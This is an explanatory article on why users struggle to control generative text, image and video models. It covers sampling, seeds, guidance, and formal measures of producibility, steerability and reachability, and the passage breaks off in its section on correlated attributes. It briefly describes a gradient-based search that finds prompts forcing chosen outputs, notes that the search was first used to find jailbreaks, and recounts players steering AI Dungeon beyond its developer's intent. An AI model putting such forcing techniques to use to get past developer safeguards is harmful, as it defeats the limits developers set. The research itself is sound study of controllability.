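# Why generative AI models can produce more than users can control

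## How generative models turn a request into an output

A generative model is a system trained on examples that produces new text, images or video in response to a prompt, which is a request in words, sometimes with pictures attached. The best models now impress experts, but a person who wants one particular result often cannot get it. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a collection of hard test prompts for image models, includes a prompt for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. The leading models rendered light and surfaces realistically but usually got the needle wrong.

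When a prompt asks for a compass needle pointing at the setting sun, a misaligned needle is easy to miss in an attractive image. Hu and colleagues check for this with a program that extends the line of the needle, traces the outline of the sun and tests whether the two meet. Ordinary photographs would rarely show this alignment, because a real needle points north and the sun sets roughly in the west. When a related prompt asked for a novelty compass whose red needle points at the noon sun, the model tended to produce an ordinary compass with its needle pointing away from the sun.

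The model received the prompt in both cases, but something else determined which way the needle pointed. The two main possible causes are chance, because the software uses random numbers, and the regularities that the model learned from its training examples. They enter the process at different points depending on what the model produces.

### Text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software cuts the prompt into tokens and passes them to the model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. The network scores every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

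Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey of image generation that also covers models of this token-by-token kind, write the probability of a whole output as a product. With c added for the prompt, it reads:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃, … | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it. The text to the right of the bar includes the user's request, any standing instructions from the developer, and every token the model has produced so far. The prompt makes some continuations more likely than others, by an amount that depends on training, but nothing in the formula requires the model to follow it.

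Chat products usually choose each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns, which makes the text more varied than always taking the most likely word would. Suppose the next word in a story about a boat could be "north" with probability 70%, "west" with 20% or "home" with 10%. A setting called temperature (T) changes these probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5 they become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at T = 2 about 52%, 28% and 20%.

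Lowering the temperature makes the output less random, but it doesn't give the user more control. It makes the model's most probable continuations even more likely, so a user who wanted the boat to go west now has a 7% chance of getting that, down from 20%. Adding "the boat goes west" to the prompt will nearly always work, because the fact is simple. Tone and proportion are harder to specify, and the user may not be able to put them into words at all.

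An early pick also constrains the later ones. Once the model has written "north", it computes every later probability for a story in which the boat went north. Many current models write long working text before the answer, which gives them a chance to catch a bad start, but they generate that text token by token too.

### Images

Most image generators with published designs are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture in many small steps. Even a small color image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, so these models usually work on a compressed grid, eight times smaller along each side, instead of the pixels themselves. A separate network then expands the finished grid into pixels.

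The training explains the procedure. In flow matching, the variant that Wu and colleagues find has displaced older ones in leading systems, the software takes a training picture x₁ and a grid of pure noise x₀ and mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁, with t somewhere between 0 and 1

The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the picture's caption, and learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀, which is the direction from the noise to the picture. When a user makes a request, there is no x₁, so the software generates fresh noise, uses the network to predict a direction, moves the grid a little way along it and repeats. Among the open models that Hu and colleagues tested, FLUX.2 dev takes 50 such steps by default and Stable Diffusion 3.5 large takes 28, while models built for speed take 4. At the start the grid is nearly all noise, so the network can predict only a rough average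 of many pictures that would suit the caption. The broad layout settles first and the fine detail last.

A text encoder, a separate network trained beforehand, converts the user's prompt into lists of numbers. The encoder may be CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, or a full language model. The image network uses these numbers at every step, commonly through cross-attention, which weights the words of the prompt differently for each region of the unfinished picture. The encoder accepts a limited number of tokens, 512 or 1,024 in the open models just mentioned, and some of the test prompts exceeded the limit.

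In many products, the encoder never receives what the user typed. Wu and colleagues describe a rewriting stage in which a language model expands a short request into a long, detailed prompt that resembles the training captions. This often improves the picture, but it also means that a second model, with its own tendencies, fills in whatever the user left open.

A number called the seed fixes the random noise that an image generator starts from, so the same seed and prompt, on the same model and settings, should give the same picture again. For *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), researchers generated about 46 million images from 1,024 seeds and trained a classifier that identified the seed from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time. Some seeds tended to give gray images whatever the prompt, others put a border around the edge, and the position and size of the main object also varied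 with the seed. Switching seeds partway through a generation had no visible effect, which suggests that nearly all of the seed's effect comes from the starting noise. But the test used a sampling method called DDIM, which in its standard form adds no fresh noise along the way, so there may have been nothing for the second seed to change.

The seed affects correctness as well as looks. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for specific numbers of objects. One seed gave the right number in 14 of 16 images and another in 3 of 16. The gap was smaller in a larger comparison of five seeds, with 480 images per seed, all meant to show four objects. The best seed was right 41.0% of the time and the worst 28.3%. Some seeds favor a layout with four separate areas, which leaves room for four objects,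 while others crowd everything into a corner.

Newer models still depend on the starting noise. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), some starting noises lead to pictures that match the prompt even when guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence, is weak, while others lead to pictures that drift from the prompt when guidance is strong. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) summarizes earlier searches, which found that the good noises for a given prompt often lie in small, sparse regions of all the possible noise. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* that even when a model can generate the image someone wants, that person typically does not know which seed would lead to it.

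This description applies to systems whose designs have been published. Some of them combine the two methods, using a token-by-token model to plan the picture and a diffusion model to render it, so both kinds of randomness apply. Google and OpenAI have disclosed almost nothing about how Nano Banana and GPT-Image work. Wu and colleagues conjecture that these products run a loop in which one model plans, another renders, and a third checks the result and triggers corrections. That would explain why they handle long lists of conditions better than open models do. If there is a checker, it evidently doesn't catch the problem with the compass.

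### Video

A video model has to do this for many frames and keep them consistent with one another. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames per second is 240 frames. A common design starts with a single block of noise for the whole clip, with time as a third dimension alongside height and width, and removes the noise from all the frames together, so each frame can use information from the others. In this design, the seed influences movement as well as layout.

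A video involves more choices than a still image, but prompts for video usually give less detail about them. "A compass on a boat at sunset" doesn't specify how the boat rocks, whether the camera moves or what happens in the fourth second, so the model fills in these details from patterns it learned in training. If the user wants the needle to point at the sun, the model has to keep it pointing there as the boat turns.

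Other models generate frames in order, each one from the frames before. GameNGen, an example in the survey by Wu and colleagues, replaces the engine of the computer game *Doom* with a diffusion model that renders each frame in response to the player's actions, so the user gives input continually instead of once at the start. A mistake in one frame becomes part of the input for the next, a problem that language models share.

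### Where the habits come from

Developers train a model in stages before anyone uses it. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and an image model learns from captioned pictures as described above. At this stage, the model is trained to produce outputs that resemble the training examples. Captions from the web rarely list the attributes of objects or how they are arranged. If a caption doesn't mention which way a needle points, a model can't learn from it to connect the words with the direction. Developers now use other models to write fuller captions. Wu and colleagues call the typical weakness of a plain text-to-image model "uncontrolled variation". In their example, a request for a red cube to the left of a blue sphere can produce an attractive picture with the two in the wrong places.

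Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as the developer wants. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good responses. The training sets become smaller and more selective, and for image models the survey describes a progression from more than 100 million examples to between 100,000 and a million chosen by experts. Instruction tuning makes the model better at following requests, but its outputs also cluster around the most frequent patterns in those examples. A small collection that reflects one taste would be enough to narrow the output. Wu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the mathematics of the training objective, but this is doubtful because the usual objective penalizes a model for leaving out kinds of examples that the data contain.

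The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a reward signal scores them, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score may come from people, from a model that predicts people's preferences, or from an automatic check such as running code. For images, the score is often available only once the picture is complete, so the training method has to determine which of the many steps contributed to it. A score for general attractiveness would not improve the compass.

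### Three questions to keep apart

Researchers noticed the mismatch between quality and control well before the current models. In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019), Jahanian, Chai and Isola found that they could make an earlier type of image generator turn a red sports car blue but not recolor a fire engine, probably because nearly all the fire engines in the training photographs were red. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues observed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers could forecast a language model's average performance from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, but could not predict what it would produce for a given input.

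After a failure like the compass, the model may be unable to produce the right picture with any prompt or seed, or it may be able to, but the user has not found a prompt and seed that work. Vafa and colleagues separate these possibilities because a model could in principle be able to produce everything people want and still give each of them a poor result. One wrong picture does not show which explanation is correct. Two hundred attempts with different prompts and seeds would give better evidence, although even if all of them failed, another attempt might still succeed.

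A model can do what its developer intends without doing what the user wants, and vice versa. In the compass example, the user and developer presumably want the same thing. But when a model declines to write malicious software, the developer is satisfied and the user does not get something the model may well be able to produce. Ganguli and colleagues describe the opposite case in AI Dungeon, a game built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with extra training for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that made the model discuss any topic they liked, so they had excellent control over it, while the company, which had set out to make a fantasy game, did not.

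## Formal definitions of capability and control

Vafa and colleagues split a user's shortfall into two terms, one for what the model can't produce and one for what it can produce but the user fails to get.

### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

Let X be the set of all possible outputs, such as every image of a given size, and let S be the model's producible set, meaning the outputs it can generate. A reward function r represents the user's goal by giving each output a score. The same picture of a boat might score 9 for someone who wants a postcard and 2 for someone who wants a diagram. Write r\*(X) for the highest score in X, r\*(S) for the highest score in S, and h for the output the user ends up with. The shortfall is r\*(X) − r(h). Subtracting r\*(S) and adding it back changes nothing:

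r\*(X) − r(h) = [r\*(X) − r\*(S)] + [r\*(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Neither can be negative, because everything in S is also in X, and h is in S.

Suppose a perfect picture of the compass would score 10. The best picture the model can make, with the needle right but the lettering on the dial slightly garbled, would score 9, and the user gives up at a picture that scores 5. The shortfall of 5 consists of a producibility gap of 1 and a steerability gap of 4. If the developer taught the model to letter the dial perfectly and changed nothing else, the user might still give up at the same picture. The producibility gap would then fall to 0 and the steerability gap would rise to 5, leaving the user no better off.

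A model that always returns the same picture of a teapot has a steerability gap of exactly 0, because every user gets the best picture it can make. It is useless to anyone who wants a different picture, and their whole shortfall is a producibility gap. Vafa and colleagues produced a milder case by limiting the number of random seeds available to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. With fewer seeds, people got closer to their target images, but the model was worse at matching images from other models. People in the same research did not find the more sophisticated DALL-E 3 harder to steer than DALL-E 2, so this trade-off does not always occur.

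The steerability gap depends on the model, but also on who the user is, how many attempts they make and what the interface lets them do, because these all affect the output h. The same model could therefore have a large gap with a text box and a smaller one with sliders. The gap is also hard to measure, since the reward function is in the user's head and nobody can search through everything a model could make. The user study that accompanies the definition avoids this difficulty by having people recreate something the model has already produced, which makes the producibility gap zero.

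The definition does not specify what it means for a model to be able to generate something. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so unless the software excludes the least likely tokens, random sampling could in principle produce any text. If this counts as being able to generate the text, the producibility gap for text is always zero and every failure is a failure of steering, which gives developers little information. A more useful definition has to set a minimum probability or specify which prompts the user may try.

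### Outputs that some prompt can force

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, through its inputs. One of its basic questions is which results an operator can reach from the system's current state. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) asked this about language models in *What's the Magic Word?*

Bhargava and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks its most likely token. The model receives a fixed passage, and the experimenter may put up to k tokens of any kind in front of it. An output is reachable from that passage if at least one choice of tokens makes the model produce it, and the reachable set consists of all such outputs. A model would be fully controllable if every possible text were reachable from every possible passage. Nobody could check that, so they use a statistical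 version. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of passages and targets if at most a fraction ε of the targets cannot be reached with up to k tokens.

The passages came from Wikipedia, and each target was a single token. By adding up to 10 tokens, the researchers could make Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, open models of the time, produce the token that came next in the article at least 97% of the time. They succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was among the model's 75 most probable tokens. When the target was drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, which they tried only with Falcon-7b, they succeeded 46% of the time. Sometimes four or fewer added tokens made one of the least likely continuations the most likely, and a token's original probability poorly predicted how many added tokens it would take.

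Two search programs found these prompts. The first, used for prompts of up to three tokens, tries every token in the vocabulary directly before the passage, keeps the one that makes the target most likely, and then does the same for the position before it. The second, used for longer prompts, starts from random tokens and chooses promising replacements using gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the result. In each of 34 rounds, it tests 768 altered prompts and keeps the best. This took about two minutes per target on one data-center chip for the smaller models, and four to eight minutes on four chips for Falcon-40b.

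A successful search proves that a target is reachable, but a failed search proves nothing, so the percentages are minimums. To show that something is out of reach takes a mathematical argument, and Bhargava and colleagues have one for self-attention, the part of a language model in which the tokens exchange information. The result of self-attention at each position is a weighted average of contributions from all the tokens, so it splits into a part that comes from the fixed passage and a part that comes from the added tokens. Let dᵢ be the size of the component at position i, computed from the passage alone, that points away from the desired result. The target is unreachable if, at any position,

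dᵢ > k · γᵢ

where γᵢ limits how much one added token can do to cancel that component. It depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the maximum size of the added tokens' vectors. If d is 12 and γ is 1, no prompt of 11 tokens or fewer can work. A prompt of 12 might, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

*When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey of this research, combines the two results. The prompts that a search finds set a lower bound on the reachable set, and the theory sets an upper bound for self-attention. These bounds leave most of the question open, because the theorem covers a single layer, while a complete model stacks dozens of them with other operations in between. This work therefore doesn't show whether the 54% of random tokens that the search failed to force are impossible to force or just need prompts that are hard to find.

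Even when a prompt that produces the target exists, a user is unlikely to find it. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, which makes more than 10⁴⁸ possible prompts of ten tokens. The search programs measure how likely each candidate prompt makes the target, so they need the target in advance and access to the model's probabilities or gradients. A chat user sees only the finished outputs and usually doesn't have the exact text they want in advance. The programs also don't require a prompt to mean anything, so the one they find may be a string nobody would think of typing. These searches target a single token, while most users want at least a paragraph.

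In Vafa and colleagues' terms, these experiments are evidence about the best score a model can deliver, and they do not show how large the steerability gap can be. They matter more to an attacker, who may have a target in mind, a copy of the model and plenty of time. The second search program was first used to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce material its developer trained it to refuse.

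### Conversations as a control process

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, examine requests closer to the ones people actually make, and allow several turns of conversation. Their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *A Formal Controllability Toolkit for Black-Box Generative Models*. They treat the model as a closed box that turns the conversation so far into a new output:

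xₜ = φ(everything before turn t), and yₜ = readout(xₜ)

The starting state, x₀, is the text that opens the conversation. The user's messages are the control inputs, φ is the model, and the readout is a measurement of the output, such as its length or the number of cars in a picture. The reachable set from a given x₀ contains every value of y that some permitted series of messages can produce by turn t.

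Controllability is a stricter requirement, because a person who wants a five-letter word should be able to get one however the conversation began. A set of values is controllable if the user can reach all of them from every starting state. A single awkward opening could rule out a value under that definition, so Cheng and colleagues use a looser one. The α-controllable set contains the values that are reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of the starting states. In their example, the user requests text of 1 to 10 characters, and the conversation has four possible openings. If only lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are reachable from at least three of the four openings, they make up the α-controllable set for α = 0.25.

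A model that can produce every length from 1 to 10 characters may still be poorly calibrated, returning 8 characters when the user asks for 3. The researchers measure calibration by checking whether larger requests give larger results, whether the relationship is linear, and how far the result is from the request on average.

Two simplifications make the sets measurable. For a continuous attribute, such as formality on a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers divide the scale into bins and accept anything within a chosen tolerance. They also ignore any bin whose probability is below a threshold p when they draw requests at random from a distribution they choose. The threshold gives "can generate" the cutoff it lacked, but it also changes what "reachable" means. Bhargava and colleagues count a result as reachable if any prompt produces it, whereas the *GenCtrl* tests count it as unreachable if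 it needs a prompt that the random requests hardly ever include.

### How many conversations a guarantee takes

Suppose there are N bins and each comes up with probability at least p. One random conversation misses a given bin with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent conversations all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one of the N bins is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping this below a chosen error δ₁ requires

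m ≥ log(δ₁/N) / log(1 − p)

and m also has to be at least N. With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ₁ = 0.001, the formula gives 179.6, so the researcher needs 180 conversations from each starting state.

The second theorem covers the number of starting states, k. The procedure estimates the reachable set from each one and keeps only the bins that appear in all k estimates. A bin that doesn't belong in the α-controllable set is reachable from fewer than 1 − α of the starting states, so it survives all k checks with a probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. A standard result called Markov's inequality then limits the chance that the wrongly kept bins exceed a tolerance ε to (1 − α)ᵏ/ε. Keeping that chance below δ₂ requires

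k ≥ log(ε · δ₂) / log(1 − α)

With α = 0.1 and both ε and δ₂ at 0.05, this gives 56.9, which rounds up to 57 starting states. The whole test takes 57 × 180 = 10,260 conversations and requires no knowledge of how the model works. The overall confidence is (1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₁)ᵏ, which is 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷, or about 90%.

However, the guarantee limits only how much the procedure wrongly keeps, not how much it wrongly discards. When α is 0.1, a value that is reachable from 95% of starting states belongs in the set. But a single failure removes it, and the chance that all 57 sampled starting states can reach it is only about 5%. Cheng and colleagues' claim that their procedure never loses a value that belongs is right for values reachable from every starting state, but not for the looser set they report. A verdict of "not controllable" may therefore reflect failures from only a few starting states. In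 *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) describe a softer rule that keeps any value reached from at least 1 − α of the sampled starting states. This would mostly fix the problem, although they keep the old formula for k, whose proof relies on the strict rule.

The first theorem held up in practice. Cheng and colleagues treated 10,000 responses from the small model Gemma3-4B as the ground truth and ran their procedure 200 times. The formula required 104 samples for 95% confidence, though about 40 would have been enough.

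The number of conversations needed rises quickly for rare outputs and for combinations of attributes. With 8 bins, 95% confidence and p = 0.001, the formula gives 5,073 conversations per starting state. The paper's example, a test of whether prompts can keep a model's toxicity low, gives 2,204 for the same values, apparently because it mixes two kinds of logarithm. Six attributes with 10 bins each produce a million combined bins, so m must be at least a million. Real attributes are often correlated, which reduces the number of combinations that matter. Cheng and colleagues suggest coarse categories such as "safe" and "unsafe" where the full grid would be too large.

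### Experiments with text

In the main experiment, three small open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, had to write a story with a given percentage of formality, which a separate classifier scored. Each conversation began with an opening, written by another model, that was unrelated to the task. When a story missed the target, the model received an automatic message with the requested and measured scores and whether the story was too formal or too informal, for up to five turns. In half the tests, the first request also included five examples, from "hey man how's it goin" at 0% to an invitation beginning "Kind sir" at 100%.

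Without examples, none of the models became fully controllable within five turns, and all leaned toward formal language. According to Amo Alonso and Pavone, Gemma3-4B's controllable set covered barely half the range. Their description of the rest as certified unreachable is too strong, because the test used only one wording for the request and one for the feedback. Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some input could produce the requested formality levels, so the failure was in steering the models to them.

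With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B could not. A single turn with examples did more than five turns of feedback without them for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but less for SmolLM3-3B.

The feedback often made a model overshoot the target instead of moving gradually closer, even though the model was given both the target and its last score. Qwen3-4B usually copied the example nearest to the request and changed a word or two. Asked for 25.65%, it wrote a line about being tired of the weather that scored 12.27%, then one about being fed up with the rain that scored 25.24%. Asked for 96.31%, it wrote a long, stiff paragraph and then four versions of "Kindly proceed to the designated location", the fourth identical to the first. Every score was at least 99.6%, which still counted as a success because the experiment allowed an error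 of 10 percentage points.

A person might not do better at this task. The percentages come from the classifier, which gave 64% to a story in which a traveler "checked her ticket" and boarded a train, and 76% to one in which she "presented her ticket" and took a seat. Some of the calibration error probably comes from the models' unfamiliarity with the classifier's scale. The other text tasks don't have this problem because a program measures their outputs by counting. The table gives the share of the requested values that each model could reach from the sampled starting states, with five examples and five turns.

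| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 100% | less than all | all | all |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | less than 80% | less than 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An odd or an even number | less than all | all | less than all |

The models' ranking changes from task to task. Gemma3-4B did best on word length but failed to produce both odd and even numbers from every starting state, which is a trivial task for a person. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number but still counted as uncontrollable. This may be due to the strict rule for combining starting states, since a single state that always led to odd numbers would be enough to make the model count as uncontrollable.

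Average word length was the hardest task. Qwen3-4B often defaulted to stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. An average of 10 letters per word is unusual for an English sentence, and the prompt's example of one was wrong, because the words in "Stop redistribution!" average 9 letters.

These tests always took the model's most likely token. When Cheng and colleagues repeated them with random sampling, the results were more scattered and less faithful to the requests, but the broad pattern stayed the same.

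Larger models did better in tests of Qwen3 versions from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), all given no examples. The controllable share of the formality range kept growing with model size. Calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and largely leveled off from about 4 billion. Even the largest version missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for random stories. For word length, the improvement came suddenly at 4 billion parameters.

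The results don't show how the leading commercial models, which are far larger than any of these, would perform. Increasing model size further might keep improving coverage but do little for calibration, though a few versions of one model family are weak evidence for that. Cheng and colleagues also stress that each guarantee holds only for the chosen requests, starting states and measurement. A different wording of the request would need a new test.

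### Experiments with images

For image models, the researchers used very plain prompts and always started from an empty conversation. These experiments therefore test calibration and what is reachable from one starting state, but they can't show whether a model is controllable from many starting states.

The first prompt specified a white background and between 0 and 20 objects of one kind, for 80 kinds of everyday object. An object detector counted the results. The best model, FLUX-s, followed the requests fairly well, with a correlation above 0.9 between the number requested and the number counted. Its typical error was still about 3.5 objects, compared with about 7 for random guesses over the same range. The results also varied widely by kind of object. The detector may have caused some of the error, since it had to count up to 20 objects in one image.

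Placing a single object was harder. Each prompt asked for the object in the center or one of the four corners, but the models tended to put it in the center regardless. They used the bottom corners less often and the top corners least. FLUX-s used all five positions and was the most accurate, but it was far from reliable.

The last test used requests for a percentage of color saturation, from 0 (gray) to 100 (vivid). The models FLUX-s and SDXL produced pictures across the entire range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. *GenCtrl* calls saturation "not controllable" in its main text but calls these two models "theoretically controllable" in the figure caption. The caption is right under the formal definition, because some request led to each level of saturation. A user could get a picture with 80% saturation by trying one number after another, but asking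 for 80% would hardly make that result more likely.

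## Proposed explanations for the gap

Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for failures like the one with color saturation. Five of them assume that the model could have produced the right result, and several of these may contribute to the same failure. The sixth is that the model can't produce it.

### Requests contain too little information

A 50-word prompt written with a vocabulary of 50,000 words conveys at most 50 × log₂ 50,000 bits, or about 780. Real sentences convey far less, because some words are much more likely than others in any given context. *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* (Gong and Gong, 2026) uses a language model's probabilities to estimate that a 30-word caption carries about 100 nats, or 144 bits. At that rate, a 50-word prompt carries about 240 bits.

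An uncompressed color image of 512 by 512 pixels takes 6.3 million bits, but most of that is redundant because neighboring pixels resemble each other. Gong and Gong's image code uses about 2,500 nats, or 3,600 bits, for a smaller image of 256 by 256 pixels, and a code for a faithful copy would need several times more. Even at 3,600 bits, a 30-word caption leaves about 3,460 bits unspecified, so more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different pictures could share it. *World Narrative Model for Highly Controllable Video Generation* (2026), which promotes its team's own system, similarly argues that a few words cannot specify a joint angle, a light position or a camera path in a video, so the model has to supply them.

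For a user with a target in mind, prompting is therefore a compression problem. *AtelierEval* (2026) treats the prompt as the only route from the target picture to the model, so the user has to put the picture into words while losing as little as possible of what matters. Longer descriptions may not solve this. *SDGIC* (2025), a paper on image compression, warns that too much detail in a caption can add confusion without capturing the fine visual detail.

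Users also have good reasons to say less than they could. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model a person whose preference lies somewhere on a single scale, such as the length of an abstract or the political leaning of an article. The person sends an imprecise message s, and the AI combines it with μ, the average preference in the population:

output = w · s + (1 − w) · μ

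The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the precision of the message. The effort this precision takes is proportional to −½ ln(1 − w). Moving the output 90% of the way from the average to the person's own preference takes 1.15 nats, moving it 99% of the way takes 2.3, and an exact match would take infinitely many. Someone whose preference is twice as far from the average needs another 0.35 nats to get equally close.

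In this model, people with ordinary tastes do best to accept the AI's default output. People with unusual tastes do best to tell the AI what they want, and those with the most unusual tastes do best to work without it. People between the ordinary and the unusual end up furthest from what they wanted, because the default is just good enough that they don't bother to explain. Castro and colleagues assume an AI that knows the population's preferences perfectly, so the shortfall doesn't depend on any defect in the AI.

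If missing information were the main cause, errors would fall on details the prompt leaves open, and adding more detail or a reference picture would correct them. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) supports this view. It argues that the main difficulty is that people struggle to put their visual intentions into words, and describes a system that lets them choose between pictures instead.

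But many errors contradict what the prompt states. GenEval is a test with short prompts that specify objects, colors, numbers and positions. Among the models that Gong and Gong compared, those with an overall score of at least 0.80 drew single objects almost perfectly, yet all but one scored below 0.65 on either counting or position. The compass prompt also states where the needle should point, and specifying one of eight directions takes only three bits. Missing information therefore doesn't explain why the needle points the wrong way, although it does explain other differences between the picture and what the user imagined.

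### Common combinations override the request

A model trained to resemble its examples learns which pictures are common as well as which pictures suit a caption. Bayes' rule combines the two, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

p(picture | prompt) ∝ p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)

The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how common the picture is before any prompt. The second is how well the prompt fits the picture. Suppose the usual picture has a prior of 0.99 and the odd one that the user wants has a prior of 0.01, but the prompt fits the odd one ten times better. The two products are then in the ratio 0.99 to 0.10, so the prompt raises the odd picture's probability from 1% to only about 9%.

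Image generators usually counter this with guidance, which raises the fit to a power w:

p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)ʷ

At weight 2, the odd picture's advantage in fit grows from 10 to 100, and its probability rises to 50%. At weight 3, the advantage is 1,000 and the probability is 91%.

The software cannot calculate these probabilities for real images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way around this that most image generators now use. During training, they blanked out the label for a random share of the pictures, so that one network learned to remove noise both with and without a request. (Blanking 10% or 20% worked about equally well, and 50% was worse.) At every generation step, the software runs the network twice and exaggerates the difference:

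guided prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

At weight 1, this is the ordinary prediction. Ho and Salimans use w for the weight minus 1, so published settings are not always comparable. The method is called "classifier-free" because an earlier one, by Dhariwal and Nichol, needed a separate classifier trained on noisy images.

Guidance doubles the computation at each step and makes results less varied and less natural. Ho and Salimans tested it on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. The Inception score, which is high when a classifier confidently recognizes the subjects, rose from 54 at weight 1 to 260 at weight 5. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones, improved slightly from 1.8 to 1.55 at weight 1.1 but worsened to 26 by weight 5. The strongly guided pictures looked more alike and had saturated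 colors. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports the same loss of variety in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the weight rises from 3.5 to 7.5. Chidambaram and colleagues give a reason in a theoretical analysis, which *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) summarizes. In simple cases, strong guidance pushes results to the edge of the range that fits the prompt, and small errors in the network's predictions can then push them outside it.

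Real generators follow the power formula only approximately. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove this with examples simple enough to solve exactly. In one example, each result is a single number, and the variance is 2 across all results and 1 among those that fit the request. At weight 3, the formula gives a variance of 0.5, but two standard sampling methods give 0.39 and 0.25, so they remove more variety than the formula implies.

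Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the exact distribution for samplers that add no fresh noise during generation. It is the power formula multiplied by a correction that lowers the probability of pictures whose path out of the noise crosses regions where the predictions with and without the prompt disagree strongly. They also show that a constant guidance weight concentrates its effect in the early, noisy steps. A schedule that spread the effect more evenly reduced oversaturation in three versions of Stable Diffusion.

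Percentages like 9, 50 and 91 therefore illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how a real generator would behave. Bayes' rule also does not explain why ordinary requests need guidance. Bradley and Nakkiran point out that without guidance (weight 1), even large models tend to produce pictures that are incoherent and do not match the prompt, whereas a model that had learned its training data perfectly would produce coherent ones.

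If common combinations cause the errors, the errors should lean toward the usual picture instead of scattering in all directions. They should also be more frequent for rarer combinations, and moderately stronger guidance should reduce them. An early generator's failure to recolor a fire engine fits this pattern, while a compass needle that pointed in a random direction each time would not.

### The request gives the generator no usable direction

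Guidance can only amplify a preference that the prompt creates. If the prompt fits the usual picture and the odd one equally well, the ratio of the fits is 1. Raising 1 to any power still gives 1, so the odd picture stays at 1% whatever the guidance weight. This could happen when the training captions rarely mention an attribute or often get it wrong.

The words may still reach the generator and change its output. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing a number word above ten changes how many objects appear, but not consistently in the requested direction.

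Some image generators use little of the information in the encoded prompt. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoding of each word with its average over unrelated sentences that have the same word in the same position. This removes what the encoder had encoded about the relations between words, such as which of two boxes is white. Three open image models still produced pictures about as good and as faithful to the prompt as before, evidently because the image network infers these relations from the meaning and order of the words. A generator can therefore leave some encoded information unused without making its pictures much less faithful to the prompt.

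High similarity between a model's internal codes also calls for caution, because small differences can be enough to guide the output. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the codes for different image categories were more than 99% alike in direction, yet deleting up to two thirds of each code's dimensions hardly affected the pictures.

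If this explanation is right, stronger guidance would change the output more without bringing it closer to the request, and synonyms would not help. A program that reads the encoder's output should still be able to recover the request. The clearest confirmation would be a model that fails with words but succeeds with a sketch or a layout, because this would show that it can draw the result.

### Attributes that occur together change together

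*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example of correlated attributes, foot length and body height. People can imagine a tall person with small feet, but a model learns from pictures in which tall people usually have large feet.

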